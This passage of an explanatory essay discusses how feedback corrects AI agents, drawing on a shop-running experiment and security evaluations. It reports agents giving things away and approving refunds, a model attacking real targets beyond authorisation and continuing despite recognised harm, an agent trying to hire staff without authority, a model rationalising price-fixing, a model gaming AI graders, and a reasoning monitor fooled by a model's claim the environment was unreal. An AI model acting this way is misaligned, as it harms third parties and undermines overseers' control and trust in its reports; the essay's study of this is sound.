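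The agent did this with help from people, who had studied the first month's mistakes and written the lessons into its setup, rather than by learning from its losses alone. Besides newer models, it got software that always displayed what the shop had paid for each item, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, in which checklists preserve what earlier employees learned from mistakes.

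Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, to stop the first from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop even more per sale. It approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so they had similar blind spots. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, earlier feedback had favored behavior better suited to a chatbot than to a shopkeeper.

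Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, also makes Vending-Bench, a simulated test of the same kind of work. Anthropic thinks simulations are limited because real customers keep doing things nobody planned for. For example, one employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents supported the idea until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions, and the chief executive cancelled the plan. When somebody reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and $10 was well below California's minimum wage.

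### Knowing what people would object to

An agent may do something objectionable because it did not foresee the objection, or it may foresee the objection and go ahead anyway. A rough way to tell which is to state the objection and see how the agent responds. The onion deal ended as soon as somebody explained the law. In one of the security incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. But when Claude Mythos 5 was given clearer evidence, it mostly mentioned the possible harm and continued.

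The same Anthropic assessment mentions a simpler case of a model not acting on what it knew. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing. It had earlier described price-fixing as unethical, so reading more about competition law would not have helped.

The two are not always easy to tell apart. The law on onions is public and the models may well have read about it, so they could have had the knowledge and not used it, as with the car wash question. A sentence from a colleague was enough in either case.

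Explanations helped in these cases. A bare "no" to the onion contract might only have led the agents to offer a different price. Explaining why works better when a model needs to avoid something it hasn't thought of, and the model can use the reason immediately, without any training. But it may need to be told again next time, which matters most for local knowledge, such as what one customer dislikes.

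Negative feedback without an explanation is better suited to a model that knows what to do but doesn't do it. Such a model only needs a stronger tendency to act on what it knows, and rewards and penalties in training are good at changing tendencies. For example, a model that sometimes condemns price-fixing already produces the better behaviour, so training can reinforce it.

There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to its RL reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI gave its models security tasks that were difficult or impossible within the permitted limits. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never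 did. But neither company separates the effect of people's objections from that of the rest of the training. In Anthropic's simulation, the models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Feedback of this kind also depends on a grader that isn't fooled. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. If such a monitor had been used as a grader in training, it would have rewarded the excuse. Mowshowitz complains of something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. Someone who has to clean up afterwards would be harder to fool, but would object only after the damage was done.
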